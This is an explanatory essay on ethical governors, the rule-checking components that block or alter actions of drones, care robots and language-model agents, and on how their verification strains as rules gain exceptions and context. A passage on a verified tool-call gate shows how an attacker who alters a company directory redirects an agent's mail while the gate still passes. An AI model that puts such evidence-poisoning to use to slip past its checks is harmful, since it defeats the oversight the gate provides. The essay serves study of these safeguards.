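# Whether an ethical governor can stay small as its rules become context-sensitive

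## What is an ethical governor, and why is it meant to be small?

An ethical governor is a separate component of an autonomous system that checks each action the system proposes against a set of rules and blocks or changes actions that break them. Other parts of the system plan the actions, and the governor sits between those parts and whatever would carry the actions out, such as motors, weapons, or an AI agent's software tools.

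An early example involves a simulated armed drone on a fixed patrol route. The drone is authorized to attack enemy soldiers inside certain zones, and its control software proposes an attack on every enemy it identifies. In one zone, it finds a group of soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery and proposes to attack them. The governor has a rule against attacks near cultural landmarks, which include cemeteries. It blocks the attack and tells the planning software which rule the attack would have broken, and the drone returns to its patrol.

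Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built this governor at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009, with funding from the US Army. They named it after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe bounds. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes it as the system usually credited as the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. Arkin later adapted the design for healthcare with Jaeeun Shim. Their version monitors a Parkinson's patient and a caregiver for cues such as raised voices, and intervenes with a remark or a gesture. *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control* (2026) combined symbolic rules with a learned estimate of ethical risk, for robots that handle objects. Language-model agents have governors too, usually a tool-call gate, which allows or blocks each call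 the agent makes to an outside tool such as a mail server.

### How the 2009 governor reaches a verdict

The formal requirement is short. No response that reaches the robot's actuators may be both lethal and unethical. If the controller proposes such a response, the governor replaces it with the null response, which means doing nothing. In a later account, *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner also let the governor substitute an acceptable alternative. The governor examines only lethal responses, and its main task is to decide whether each one is unethical.

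First, an evidence generator turns sensor readings, information about the target, the proposed action and mission data (such as the boundaries of the permitted zones) into predicates, which are yes-or-no statements about the situation. For the funeral, these include "the target is within a kill zone" and "the target is near a cultural landmark". The generator posts the predicates on a shared store called the evidence blackboard and recomputes them each time the controller proposes a new action.

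Another component then fetches the rules in force. They come from two databases, one for the laws of war, which nobody can alter without a special two-key permission, and one for the rules of engagement of the particular mission. Each rule, or "constraint", is a record with these fields:

- its type, either a prohibition or an obligation;
- its origin, for instance the laws of war;
- a flag that marks it as active or inactive, which also gives operators a way to override it;
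- a brief description and a full one, in ordinary language;
- a classification, which settles the order in which the governor applies constraints;
- its logical form, the formula that the machine evaluates.

The descriptions let human operators learn why the governor stopped an attack. Only the formula connects the rule to the facts. For the cemetery, the formula is "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark", where "discriminated" means the system has distinguished the target from civilians and other things it may not attack.

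The constraint interpreter, a small logic program written in Lisp, now puts the predicates from the blackboard into the formulas. Every prohibition has to come out false and at least one obligation has to come out true. With prohibitions F₁ to Fₙ and obligations O₁ to Oₘ, the governor lets a lethal action go forward only if

(¬F₁ ∧ ¬F₂ ∧ … ∧ ¬Fₙ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ∨ Oₘ).

The governor blocks an attack if even one prohibition applies, or if nothing in the rules of engagement requires the attack. It sends its verdict to the lethality permitter, the gateway between the controller and the actuators, which replaces a suppressed action with a non-lethal one.

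An attack that passes both tests still has to be proportionate. A collateral damage estimator searches the available weapons and release positions, rules out those that would break a prohibition, and compares the expected harm with a table of tolerable harm for five levels of military necessity. In a second simulated mission, the drone found an enemy convoy near a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor selected a release position for a 500-pound bomb that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. So the 2009 design could already change an action as well as veto it.

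Arkin, Ulam and Duncan did not regard the interpreter as central, and wrote that a more sophisticated reasoning engine could replace it "without loss of generality". That is a fair claim about what the architecture can do, but it is less obviously fair when applied to what people have to trust, since a more sophisticated engine is also a bigger program to check.

The design also assumes that the governor receives accurate information. It expects the perceptual system to give each target a class, such as combatant, and a measure of certainty, which the governor compares with a threshold fixed before the mission. Arkin and colleagues called accurate target discrimination "a major assumption of this research". They later conceded that it was beyond the state of the art in most situations, though they expected machines to eventually do it better than people. The simulations did not test this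 assumption because, as Dennis and Fisher observe, each scenario gave the governor the necessary information at the start. The weapon statistics were also hypothetical, including the 2,000-foot radius within which the heavy bomb would harm non-combatants. The simulations did show that the logic gives the intended verdict when the information is correct.

### Why a small component

The 2009 design makes the governor a separate component so that any proposed lethal act must pass a second check. The argument for keeping such a component small is older and comes from computer security.

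In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but feared that a legitimate user would write a program to take over the machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) proposed a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Nobody may be able to tamper with the mechanism, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough that people can be sure their analysis and tests of it are complete. Size matters because all the security of the system rests on this one part, so there is no basis for certifying the system unless somebody establishes that the part works in every case.

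Anderson applied the test to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. With its supporting software, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which he judged far too many to analyse completely. Attacks by friendly experts could not replace that analysis, because they can reveal flaws but cannot show that a system is secure.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, turned the requirement into a design principle, economy of mechanism: keep the design as simple and small as possible. Engineers give this advice about all systems, but Saltzer and Schroeder stressed it for protection mechanisms because, unlike most errors, one that allows forbidden access doesn't show up in normal use. Ordinary users never attempt that access, so someone has to find the error by reading the program line by line, which only works if the program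 is short. *NOMOS* (2026), which describes a way to compile written policies into tool-call gates, restates the principle alongside the requirement that the gate check every access.

Much the same reasoning applies to an ethical governor. For example, if a drone never encounters a funeral, its behavior won't reveal a fault in its cemetery rule.

### Engine, rules and evidence

But a governor may be small in one respect and very large in another. Its trusted part is everything that must work correctly for its guarantee to hold. This includes the rule engine, which applies the rules to the facts and returns a verdict; the rule set, which is stored as data that the engine reads; and the evidence sources, which are the sensors, records, simulators or learned models used to determine whether each predicate is true. In the 2009 governor, the engine is the Lisp interpreter and the code around it,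 the rule set is the two databases and the table of tolerable damage, and the evidence comes from the drone's perception, its maps and its weapon statistics.

When people call a governor small, they are often describing the size of its engine. Rule sets, however, grow quickly even for modest jobs. Dennis and Fisher cite a care robot with six possible actions whose ethical principle divided the options into 13 regions, each with its own combination of ethical features. To get their evidence, the governors and other logic-based systems in Dennis and Fisher's survey either used very simple methods or relied on an oracle, a stand-in that supplies the right facts.

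*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a tool-call gate for language-model agents whose core is written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. In its running example, an agent has to send the public part of a private report to Alice, once, at the address in a company directory. Before the mail tool runs, the core checks the origin of the text, the recipient and the number of attempts, and its functions come with proofs. Yet if an attacker has altered the directory, the report goes to the wrong address even though the gate follows its lookup rule correctly. The gate also cannot enforce a requirement that the application's developers leave out of the policy. The paper lists what else must be trusted: the Python code that translates policies and passes calls along, the Lean compiler, the scanners, the declared behaviour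 of the tools, and the judgment of any human reviewer.

The reference monitor had the same gap in 1972. Anderson noted that it presupposes positive identification of every user at all times, but he left the means of identification outside the concept. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that a narrow concentration on protection mechanisms could produce "false confidence in the system as a whole". Keeping the rules in one module and the evidence in others, as Dennis and Fisher propose, is still useful because engineers can then verify the ethical reasoning on its own and test the accuracy of the evidence by whatever methods suit it. The danger is that people will cite the verification of the reasoning as if it also showed that the evidence was accurate.

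### Wrong verdicts and wrong rules

A governor makes a false veto when it blocks an acceptable action, and a false permit when it allows an action it should have blocked. Either can happen even with a flawless engine, because its data can be wrong. If the drone's map omits the cemetery, the prohibition evaluates to false and the attack on the funeral may go ahead. If the map marks a quarry as a cemetery, the governor wrongly blocks an attack on the quarry.

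People are more likely to notice a wrongful refusal than a wrongful permission. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended that a system refuse by default and grant access only on explicit grounds, because its mistakes then tend to be wrongful refusals, which somebody soon complains about. A mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let something through, and nobody may notice. The 2009 governor combines both arrangements, since its obligations work as explicit grounds and its prohibitions as exclusions. Complaints about any governor would probably be mostly about false vetoes, so its designers would probably face more pressure to loosen it than to tighten it.

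People can disagree about whether a veto is false. Arkin and colleagues loosely based their funeral scenario on a real event, and a 2006 episode in Afghanistan matches it closely. According to CBS News' *U.S. To Probe Leaked Photo Of Taliban*, American forces watched a large group of insurgents, 190 by one count, and considered bombing them, but held back after working out that the men were in a cemetery and probably burying their dead. An officer involved told NBC News of the frustration that followed. The military defended the decision and said that its forces "hold themselves to a higher moral and ethical standard than their enemies". The disagreement was about the rule itself, since everyone accepted the facts and how the rule applied to them.

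Engineers distinguish verification, which shows that a system meets its specification, from validation, which shows that the specification is the one people want. Dennis and Fisher similarly say that errors can arise both in implementing a set of rules and in writing rules that reflect our values. Verification of such systems is possible. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) reports a proof that an agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan to choose. The proof does not cover the evidence behind what the agent knows, and "unethical" means whatever the rules count as unethical. An early policy for the report to Alice had a fault in the rules themselves, because it allowed any public text to go to her, even if the text did not come from the report. The monitor enforced that policy correctly, and its developers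 had to add a rule.

In 2006, defense officials told reporters that they could not promise always to spare religious and cultural sites, because militants often take cover in them. A commander who agrees might want an exception to the cemetery rule for fighters shooting from among the graves. The exception adds one clause to the logical form, and the interpreter can stay the same. But some part of the system must now tell from the air whether the men in the cemetery are shooting or mourning, and if it is wrong, the governor permits the attack the rule was meant to stop. Without the exception, the governor remains easy to check but keeps blocking attacks that its own commanders consider acceptable. In general, blunt rules keep the trusted part of an ethical governor small but cause false vetoes, and the usual ways of removing false vetoes add to what people must trust.

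## What grows when a rule is given exceptions, and does the growth stop?

A robot in a care home might carry messages, talk with visitors and have access to residents' records. Suppose its governor has one rule, that the robot may not disclose health information. The rule needs two predicates, "the action discloses information to somebody" and "the information is about a resident's health", and the governor blocks the action only when both are true. Each predicate is true or false, so there are 2 × 2 = 4 possible cases, and a person can check them all in under a minute.

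It is also a bad rule. If a resident falls and an ambulance crew asks which medicines she takes, the governor blocks the answer. The home would soon want exceptions, and five are fairly obvious:

- the resident has consented to the disclosure (C);
- the recipient is a clinician who is treating her (T);
- a medical emergency requires the disclosure (E);
- a court has ordered it (O);
- the recipient is her legal guardian (G).

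If D stands for "disclosure" and H for "health information", the governor now blocks an action when

D ∧ H ∧ ¬C ∧ ¬T ∧ ¬E ∧ ¬O ∧ ¬G.

That makes seven predicates and 2⁷ = 128 cases. In 96 of them the action does not disclose health information, so the rule does not apply. The governor blocks only one of the other 32, the case where no exception holds.

Any two of the five exceptions may hold at once, which gives 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 pairs. If each exception simply permits the disclosure, the pairs don't conflict. But real exceptions usually have limits. A treating clinician may be entitled to the whole record, while an emergency may justify giving out only what the crew needs, so somebody has to decide what the robot sends to a treating clinician during an emergency. Similarly, a resident may agree to let her lawyer see everything while a court orders the release of only last year's notes. Most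 pairs will have an obvious answer, but a person still has to check each one.

With k exceptions of this kind, the rule has k extra clauses, k(k − 1)/2 pairs and 2ᵏ⁺² cases. The text grows linearly, the pairs quadratically and the cases exponentially:

| Exceptions | Predicates | Pairs of exceptions | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 | 128 |
| 10 | 12 | 45 | 4,096 |
| 20 | 22 | 190 | 4,194,304 |

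### An exception to the exceptions

Suppose a resident has fallen out with her son and does not want him to learn anything about her health. The home adds a counter-exception, "the resident has barred this recipient" (B). This eighth predicate doubles the number of cases to 256. For each of the five exceptions, the home must also decide whether the bar defeats it, so there are 32 possible policies. The guardian exception may be the hardest to decide, since the son could be her guardian, and a court may have appointed him because she can no longer make such choices herself.

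Say the home decides that the bar defeats consent, treatment and guardianship, but not an emergency or a court order. The robot may then disclose health information when

E ∨ O ∨ (¬B ∧ (C ∨ T ∨ G)),

and the governor blocks 9 of the 256 cases.

The imaginary care home's rule has a real counterpart in American privacy law, which treats emergencies and court orders the same way. *Rights to request privacy protection for protected health information*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a patient ask a healthcare provider to restrict what it discloses about her. The provider usually doesn't have to agree, but once it agrees, it must comply unless she needs emergency treatment that requires the information. Even then, the provider must ask whoever receives the information not to pass it on. The restriction also doesn't stop disclosures that the law allows without the patient's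 permission, such as those under a court order.

They also had to settle how a restriction ends. The patient can end it in writing, or orally if somebody documents it. The provider can end most restrictions by telling the patient, but only for information it creates or receives afterwards. The governor's formula treats "the resident has barred this recipient" as a single yes-or-no fact, but its value depends on a small body of law and on accurate records.

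Every predicate needs a source of evidence. For consent, it might be a folder of signed forms; for treating clinicians, a staff register and a way to recognize the person asking; for emergencies, fall sensors or a learned model; for court orders, somebody who can tell a genuine one from a forgery. The original rule needed two sources and the current one needs eight. The number of sources grows linearly, as the text does, but each clause adds one line, while a source can be an entire system.

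### Why more cases need not mean more checking

The exponential column of the table is probably the least important, though it looks the most alarming. When the robot proposes an action, the rule engine checks only one of the 256 possible cases. It looks up eight values and works through the formula once, which takes time roughly proportional to the formula's length. Its code can be the same as it was for two predicates.

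Before they put the robot to work, the engineers want to know what the governor does in every case, but they don't have to check the cases one at a time. If the action is not a disclosure, the governor allows it whatever the other seven values are, which settles 128 cases. If it is a disclosure but the information is not about health, that settles another 64. An emergency settles 32 of the remaining cases and a court order 16. The governor then blocks all 8 of the remaining cases in which the resident has barred the recipient. Consent settles 4 more, a treating clinician 2 and a guardian 1. In the final case no exception holds, and the governor blocks the action. Eight questions therefore cover all 256 cases. For a rule with twenty plain exceptions and no bar, 22 questions would cover more than four million.

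Programs that check formulas symbolically use the same kind of structure. Suppose the engineers want to prove that health information reaches a barred recipient only in an emergency or under a court order. If B is true, the bracketed part of the formula is false, so the disclosure can go ahead only if E or O is true. The proof takes one step, and it would still work if the home put thirty more exceptions inside the inner brackets. A list of exceptions with a clear order of priority is an easy case, but some formulas force the usual solvers through exponentially many steps, and exceptions that interlock in complicated ways are more likely to produce such formulas.

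A checker can therefore confirm that the formula matches the home's five decisions about the bar, but it cannot make those decisions or detect a foolish one. People must do that work during validation, and it grows with the number of interactions they have to consider. If combinations of three or more exceptions produce no unexpected interactions, the work grows roughly as shown in the table's quadratic column. The number of evidence sources grows more slowly, though each may take far more work than a decision about a pair.

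### The case that the list never ends

The home's rule may still need more exceptions. Suppose a resident's grandson visits and offers her a slice of cake with nuts in it. Her record lists a nut allergy, but the governor blocks the robot's warning because no exception applies. She has not consented to her grandson knowing about the allergy, he is neither her clinician nor her guardian, no court is involved, and there is no emergency yet.

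The home could add a sixth exception for disclosures that prevent imminent harm. It would then have to say how serious and how imminent the harm must be, and whether the robot may tell every visitor with a cough which residents have weak immune systems.

AI researchers call this kind of difficulty the qualification problem. John McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* illustrates it with a rowboat. A full rule for when a person can use the boat to cross a river must also require that there are oars and rowlocks, that they are unbroken and that they fit each other. Adding more conditions makes the rule almost impossible to apply, and anyone can still think of one that is missing. McCarthy imagined giving someone the puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. The solver suggests walking to a bridge upstream. When McCarthy rules out bridges, the solver suggests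 a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When McCarthy gives up and tells him the intended answer, the solver objects that the boat might leak, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

McCarthy's remedy was to stop listing. The program has a rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and it conjectures that nothing prevents it except what follows from the facts it has. He was frank that this yields a conjecture, which is correct only if the program has taken all the relevant facts into account. A new fact can overturn it. (Researchers have since developed many formal languages for such reasoning, among them a revised version based on minimizing "abnormality" by McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*.)

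If a governor assumes that its list is complete, the danger depends on what is missing. A missing exception makes it block an acceptable disclosure, as it did with the cake, while a missing counter-exception makes it permit a bad one. For example, if a nephew bullies his aunt into signing a consent form and the rules have no counter-exception for consent under pressure, he gets her records. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default works well for a plain list of permissions, but it offers no protection here because the signed form counts as explicit grounds for disclosure.

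Lawyers have much longer experience of writing rules for situations they cannot foresee. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule against taking vehicles into a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and a child's electric toy car are doubtful. He called this uncertainty at the edges of a rule its open texture. Natural language makes it unavoidable, but Hart thought that nobody should want a perfectly detailed rule even as an ideal, because legislators do not know what combinations of circumstances the future will bring and so have not decided what they want in all of them. The people who banned vehicles had decided that a quiet park was worth the loss of cars, but had not considered whether it was worth the loss of children's toys.

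The care home's rule is vague in the same way. It is unclear whether the robot makes a disclosure if it reminds a resident to take her heart tablets while her sister is in the room. The home probably never considered this case, so consulting its intentions may not help.

Hart observed that if the world had only a finite number of features, and we knew all the ways they could combine, rules could settle everything in advance. A governor's engineers have built such a world for it, in which it can register eight features and the formula gives a verdict for all 256 combinations. The open texture has moved partly to the evidence sources, which have to classify the remark about the tablets as one thing or the other, and partly to the features that nobody included. Hart criticized legal systems that settle questions of this kind "in advance, but also in the dark". For example, a warning about the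 cake and idle gossip about the same allergy have identical values on all eight predicates, so the governor must treat them alike, no matter how well its engineers have verified it.

Some philosophers go further and deny that morality can be put into rules at all. Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of this view, called moral particularism, summarizes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. He claims that a consideration can be a reason for an action in one case and no reason, or even a reason against it, in another. For example, an act's illegality usually counts against it, but may count in its favor if the point is to protest against an intrusive law. Generalists, who believe that moral thought depends on principles, can try to save a principle by adding conditions to it. A promise gives you a reason to keep it, provided that the promised act is not immoral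 and nobody extracted the promise by threats. Dancy writes that this battle between the two sides has "no obvious stopping point". The conditions can have conditions of their own, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes that exceptions to exceptions "are not unusual".

But Dancy concedes that people may eventually run out of counterexamples and be left with a very complex condition that nobody can fault. He objects that not everything in the condition is a reason. The absence of threats, for example, allows a promise to be a reason to act, but is not itself a reason. So the long condition guarantees only that there is a reason somewhere inside it. This matters if you want to know what makes an action right, but the designer of a governor would be satisfied with the guarantee and would worry only about the condition's length.

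Showing that every list so far has been incomplete also doesn't prove that no list can be complete. The philosopher Richard Holton, though sympathetic to particularism, makes this point against it in *The Exception Proves the Rule*. He argues that the evidence is a record of failed attempts, and that it is "a long and dogmatic step" from there to the claim that no exceptionless rules exist. Hart's argument seems the most relevant to a governor because it doesn't depend on the list being infinite. Even if the disclosure rule had only forty proper exceptions, the home might know of five and have no way to tell that thirty-five were missing.

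### Short lists and closed codes

W. D. Ross's *The Right and the Good* (1930) lists the main kinds of duty as keeping promises, making up for wrongs one has done, returning favors, distributing happiness according to merit, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring others. Ross offered the list "without claiming completeness or finality". It can stay short because the duties are only prima facie, meaning that each one holds unless a more pressing duty conflicts with it. Someone who can prevent a serious accident by missing a trivial appointment with a friend should miss it. The duty to keep promises needs no exception for accidents, because the duty to help others is already on the list and matters more in this case.

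A care home could copy the approach with principles such as protecting privacy, preventing harm and respecting residents' wishes. The robot could then warn the grandson even though nobody had anticipated a case involving cake. But something has to weigh the principles against each other. Ross held that avoiding injury is generally more binding than helping, and that promises normally come before benevolence. Beyond that, a person has to study the situation and form a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is most pressing. Seven duties make 21 pairs, and a fixed ranking won't work because the outcome for each pair varies with the circumstances. A governor built this way would have very few rules and would rely on whatever forms the opinion.

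The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes how generalists have answered Dancy more directly. They say a consideration may count differently in different contexts and still follow a pattern that somebody could write down. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that there must be such a pattern because wise people can judge a wide range of new situations reliably. This would be hard to explain unless the possible reasons were finite in number, and a finite number of other factors strengthened or cancelled them in regular ways. Critics reply that we gain reliable knowledge in other fields without principles, and that moral skill may fail when circumstances are completely new.

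Even if McKeever and Ridge are right, a finite code may be much too long to use. Most philosophers on both sides of the debate agree that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So, in principle, a true list could match every complete description of a situation with the right verdict. Neither side counts this list as a set of moral principles, because it would be vast and full of irrelevant detail. It would be like the care robot's table of 256 cases, extended to every feature of the world.

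Finite codes exist for narrow subjects, including the disclosure of health information. *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, by DeYoung, Garg and colleagues, gives complete logical versions of the parts of two American laws that govern the disclosure of personal information. HIPAA covers health records and GLBA covers financial ones. Stanford's *HIPAA as Logic Program* translates the health law statement by statement into Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules, and shows the translation beside the original so that readers can compare them. A user can describe an action, and the program reports whether it complies.

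These projects are good evidence that a real set of disclosure rules, with its exceptions, can be written in a form that a machine can apply. But DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010) formalized only seven sections of the health privacy rules, which they list in a related technical report, *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*. They explained that they could not include the rest because those sections do not state operational requirements. The section on restrictions requested by a patient is not among the seven, so their logical version leaves out the real counterpart of the care robot's counter-exception.

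Regulators decided where the legal list of exceptions ends. The federal rules on the *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information* (2021) have separate sections for disclosures for treatment and payment, disclosures that need the patient's authorization, disclosures that the patient must have a chance to object to, and disclosures that need neither authorization nor a chance to object. A provider may not make a disclosure that fits none of the permitted categories, however sensible it seems. Regulators change the list when it turns out to be wrong. They issued the section on requested restrictions in 2000 and amended it in 2002 and 2013. A governor that followed this code would be complete as of a certain date, and its engineers would have to check it again after each amendment.

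Legal philosophers disagree about whether a legal system can close a rule's list of exceptions by decree. Hart believed that a rule can bind people even if nobody could list all its exceptions: "A rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule." Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, argues that Hart was wrong to think legal rules must always be open to new exceptions. If Schauer is right, a legal system can coherently choose a closed list and accept some bad results for the sake of predictability.

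Holton suggests a way to leave the list of exceptions open without making the rule empty. Each rule gets an additional condition, "That's it", which is true when no further facts and rules supersede that rule. "Killing is wrong" then applies to a killing unless, for instance, it was done in self-defense and a more specific rule permits that. A rule engine can test part of this condition by searching its own store for a more specific rule with a different verdict. It cannot detect a rule missing from the store, so in practice a governor treats its list as closed even if its designers never meant it to be.

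Some lists of exceptions are much safer to close than others. Hart explained that a rule against killing works well because very few circumstances change our view of a killing, and the exceptions, such as self-defense, are easy to describe. A list for health information is less safe to close, because people have good reasons to share such information every day. A list for Arkin's armed drone was less safe still, even though its rules were about killing, because permitted killing is part of the drone's job in war.

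### Rules and standards

Legislators who cannot list the exceptions in advance can instead set a standard and let someone work out later what it requires. The law of negligence, for example, demands reasonable care without specifying every precaution, because the right precautions vary too much. Hart noted that a driver should normally stop and look, but perhaps not with a man bleeding to death in the car. For the robot, "disclose health information only when it is reasonable to do so" would be a standard.

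In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of the two. Rules typically cost more to create, because somebody has to work out their content beforehand, but they cost less to apply, both for people deciding how to act and for the courts that judge them afterwards. People are also more likely to follow the law if they can cheaply find out what it requires, which favors rules.

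From these two costs one can work out roughly when an exception deserves its own clause. Let a rule cost R to create and r to apply each time, and let a standard cost S and s, where R is greater than S and r is less than s. The rule is cheaper overall if the situation comes up more than

(R − S) / (s − r)

times. If writing an exception and connecting its evidence source takes forty hours longer than leaving the matter to a nurse, and saves her ten minutes on each occasion, it pays for itself after 240 disclosures. The exception for treating clinicians might reach that number within weeks. An exception for visitors with cake might never reach it.

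So there is a practical reason for the growth to stop, whether or not the full list is infinite. Designers will usually add the most common exceptions first, so each new one tends to save less time than the last. It also tends to take more work to add, because it has to be compared with every earlier exception. At some point the time saved no longer justifies the work, but a situation that arises once in ten years may still be worth a clause if a false veto would kill someone, as it could with the nut allergy.

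That still leaves the rare cases, where a governor is in a worse position than a court. A court can decide what a standard requires after the event and award damages to the injured person. The robot cannot take back a disclosure, so if its governor is to apply a standard, somebody or something must judge what the standard requires before the robot speaks. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, usefully separates how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behavior from when somebody makes the distinctions. The home can keep the rule coarse and accept false vetoes. If it wants finer distinctions, it has to trust either the people who write them in advance or whoever makes them on the spot.

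In the care home, a learned model or a nurse on call could make the judgment on the spot. The residents would then have to trust that model or nurse too, and the nurse would have to answer before the grandson hands over the plate.

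## Can a governor verified without context be made context-sensitive?

If people write the finer distinctions in advance, somebody has to check them. A group of researchers, most of them in Britain, has spent more than a decade building small ethical governors and proving properties of them. Some of these governors judge an outcome the same way in every situation, while others change their rules or values with the situation. Comparing the two kinds gives a fair idea of what context adds to the work of verification.

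### The consequence engine

In 2014 Alan Winfield and two colleagues described a robot that could save a person from walking into a hole. The robot normally avoids bumping into people, but a bump may be the only way to stop somebody. Its governor, called the consequence engine, compares alternatives, unlike Arkin's, which looked up prohibitions. Before the robot moves, the engine simulates every available action and scores the predicted outcome for each actor: 0 if safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the engine outputs the safe actions. Otherwise it outputs the actions that are least bad for the human.

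Winfield's team tried the idea on small robots, with other robots playing the humans. The robot always diverted a lone "human" heading for a hole. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* reports that when two were heading for the hole, the robot saved at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

Trials like these can't establish that the engine picks the best option every time. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield therefore rebuilt it for model checking, in which a program checks a property against every possible run of a finite model. Their version takes the actors in order of priority, humans first. For each actor, it keeps only the remaining actions with the lowest total score for that actor, then filters those for the next. Suppose one action harms only the human, while two others leave the human safe but either drop the robot into the hole or involve it in a collision. The first filter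 removes the action that harms the human, and the second removes the one that drops the robot into the hole.

They began by simulating a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle, one robot, and two humans who might step towards the hole at any moment. They proved that the robot always reached its target. They could not prove that nobody ever fell in, because the hole sometimes lay between the robot and a human. The first human never fell, while the second fell with a probability of about 0.72. But these figures depended more on the grid than on the robot's ethical rules. The robot's first move always took it to the same far corner, and a different way of choosing between equally good squares would have changed the result.

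A test program also ran the engine without an environment. It gave the engine four abstract actions, each with any combination of four outcomes: human in the hole, robot in the hole, human in a collision, robot in a collision. The model checker explored all 2¹⁶ = 65,536 combinations of these 4 × 4 = 16 independent yes-or-no facts. It confirmed that the engine selects an action that puts the human in the hole only if every other action would too.

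An action's total for the human can only be 0, 4, 10 or 14, and only a fall into the hole brings it to 10 or more. Since the engine selects only the lowest totals, it selects an action that puts the human in the hole only if every alternative does too. The checker confirmed a similar property for the robot. If the selected action drops the robot into the hole, each alternative either does the same or leaves a human in the hole or in a collision.

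In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield acknowledge that the language they wrote the engine in cannot distinguish contexts, and that an outcome "is judged equally bad no matter what the circumstances". They expected this to be too simple for many situations, especially for robots in the home that have to weigh privacy against reporting a problem. The care home's robot has to weigh the same two things.

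### What one more fact does to the proof

A care home might adopt the consequence engine and add one fact, that the person in danger is frail. A collision could easily kill a frail person, so the home would score it 12 in that context instead of 4. The engine would be unchanged, but the property about the hole would no longer hold. If one action let a frail resident fall (10) and another knocked her over (12), the engine would choose the fall. The home may even want this, but the old proof relied on 10 being more than 4. It covered the engine together with its scores, so it no longer applies when a context changes them.

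The home therefore has to repeat the check, and the new fact doubles the number of combinations to 131,072. Five such facts would give about 2.1 million combinations, and ten would give about 67 million. The number of cases for the care robot's disclosure rule grew just as fast, but a few well-chosen questions covered them all. Such shortcuts help less with Agent Java PathFinder, the model checker these researchers used, because it visits a model's states one by one and saves effort mainly when it reaches a state it has already examined.

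In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019), Bremner, Dennis and colleagues found how quickly this becomes a problem. They used two humanoid robots, one of which played a human walking towards a dangerous object. The other had a governor that followed Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, which strictly rank protecting humans first, obeying them second and protecting itself third. If the human was heading for danger, the governor could propose three points at which to intercept him. It then compared the available tasks two at a time on each law, and each comparison could favour the first task, the second or neither.

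Two tasks form one pair to compare, so the three laws allow 3³ = 27 sets of answers. Three tasks form three pairs, which allow 3⁹ = 19,683 sets of answers before counting the tie-breaking rules. In practice, the model for two tasks had 1,192 states, and the checker verified each law in under a minute. For three tasks, Bremner and colleagues gave up on verification after a week.

They got further by ruling out impossible answers, such as task 1 being safer than task 2, task 2 safer than task 3, and task 3 safer than task 1. This is reasonable, since distances in a room can't form such a cycle, and they gave informal proofs. The model then had 1,708,076 states, and checking each law took between 64 and 76 hours. They also argued that three tasks were enough because the planner generates three interception points. Yet in the rescue trials the robot chose among five options, the three points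 and two objects in the room. Five options make ten pairs, which allow about 200 trillion sets of answers if none are ruled out.

This governor's rules did depend on context in one small way. If the human was close to danger, a tie-breaking rule favored the interception point that needed the least walking, because the robot might fall over. If he was further away, another rule favored the point where the robot would wait longest, which left more room for error. With these rules switched on and the danger thresholds reduced from 1.5 meters to 1 meter, the robot intercepted the "human" much closer to the dangerous object than before. This difference could not show up in the proofs about Asimov's laws, because the checker worked from the results of the comparisons, and the thresholds that help produce those results were outside the model. Bremner and colleagues acknowledged that a robot's ethical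 behavior depends on the thresholds as well as the rules.

### One context at a time

An earlier system avoided most of this growth by allowing only one context at any moment. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues introduced ETHAN, a programming language for software agents that control uncrewed aircraft, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. The agent normally follows plans that engineers have already checked against the rules of the air. If no such plan is available, or the current one isn't working, the agent requests new ones from a separate planner, which labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. A governor built into the agent then picks the least bad plan.

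Each concern has a rank and a guard that specifies the phase of flight in which it applies. For example, moving ten meters to the left might endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless in the air. ETHAN compares two plans by the most serious concern each would violate. If those concerns have equal rank, it compares the number of violations each plan has at that rank.

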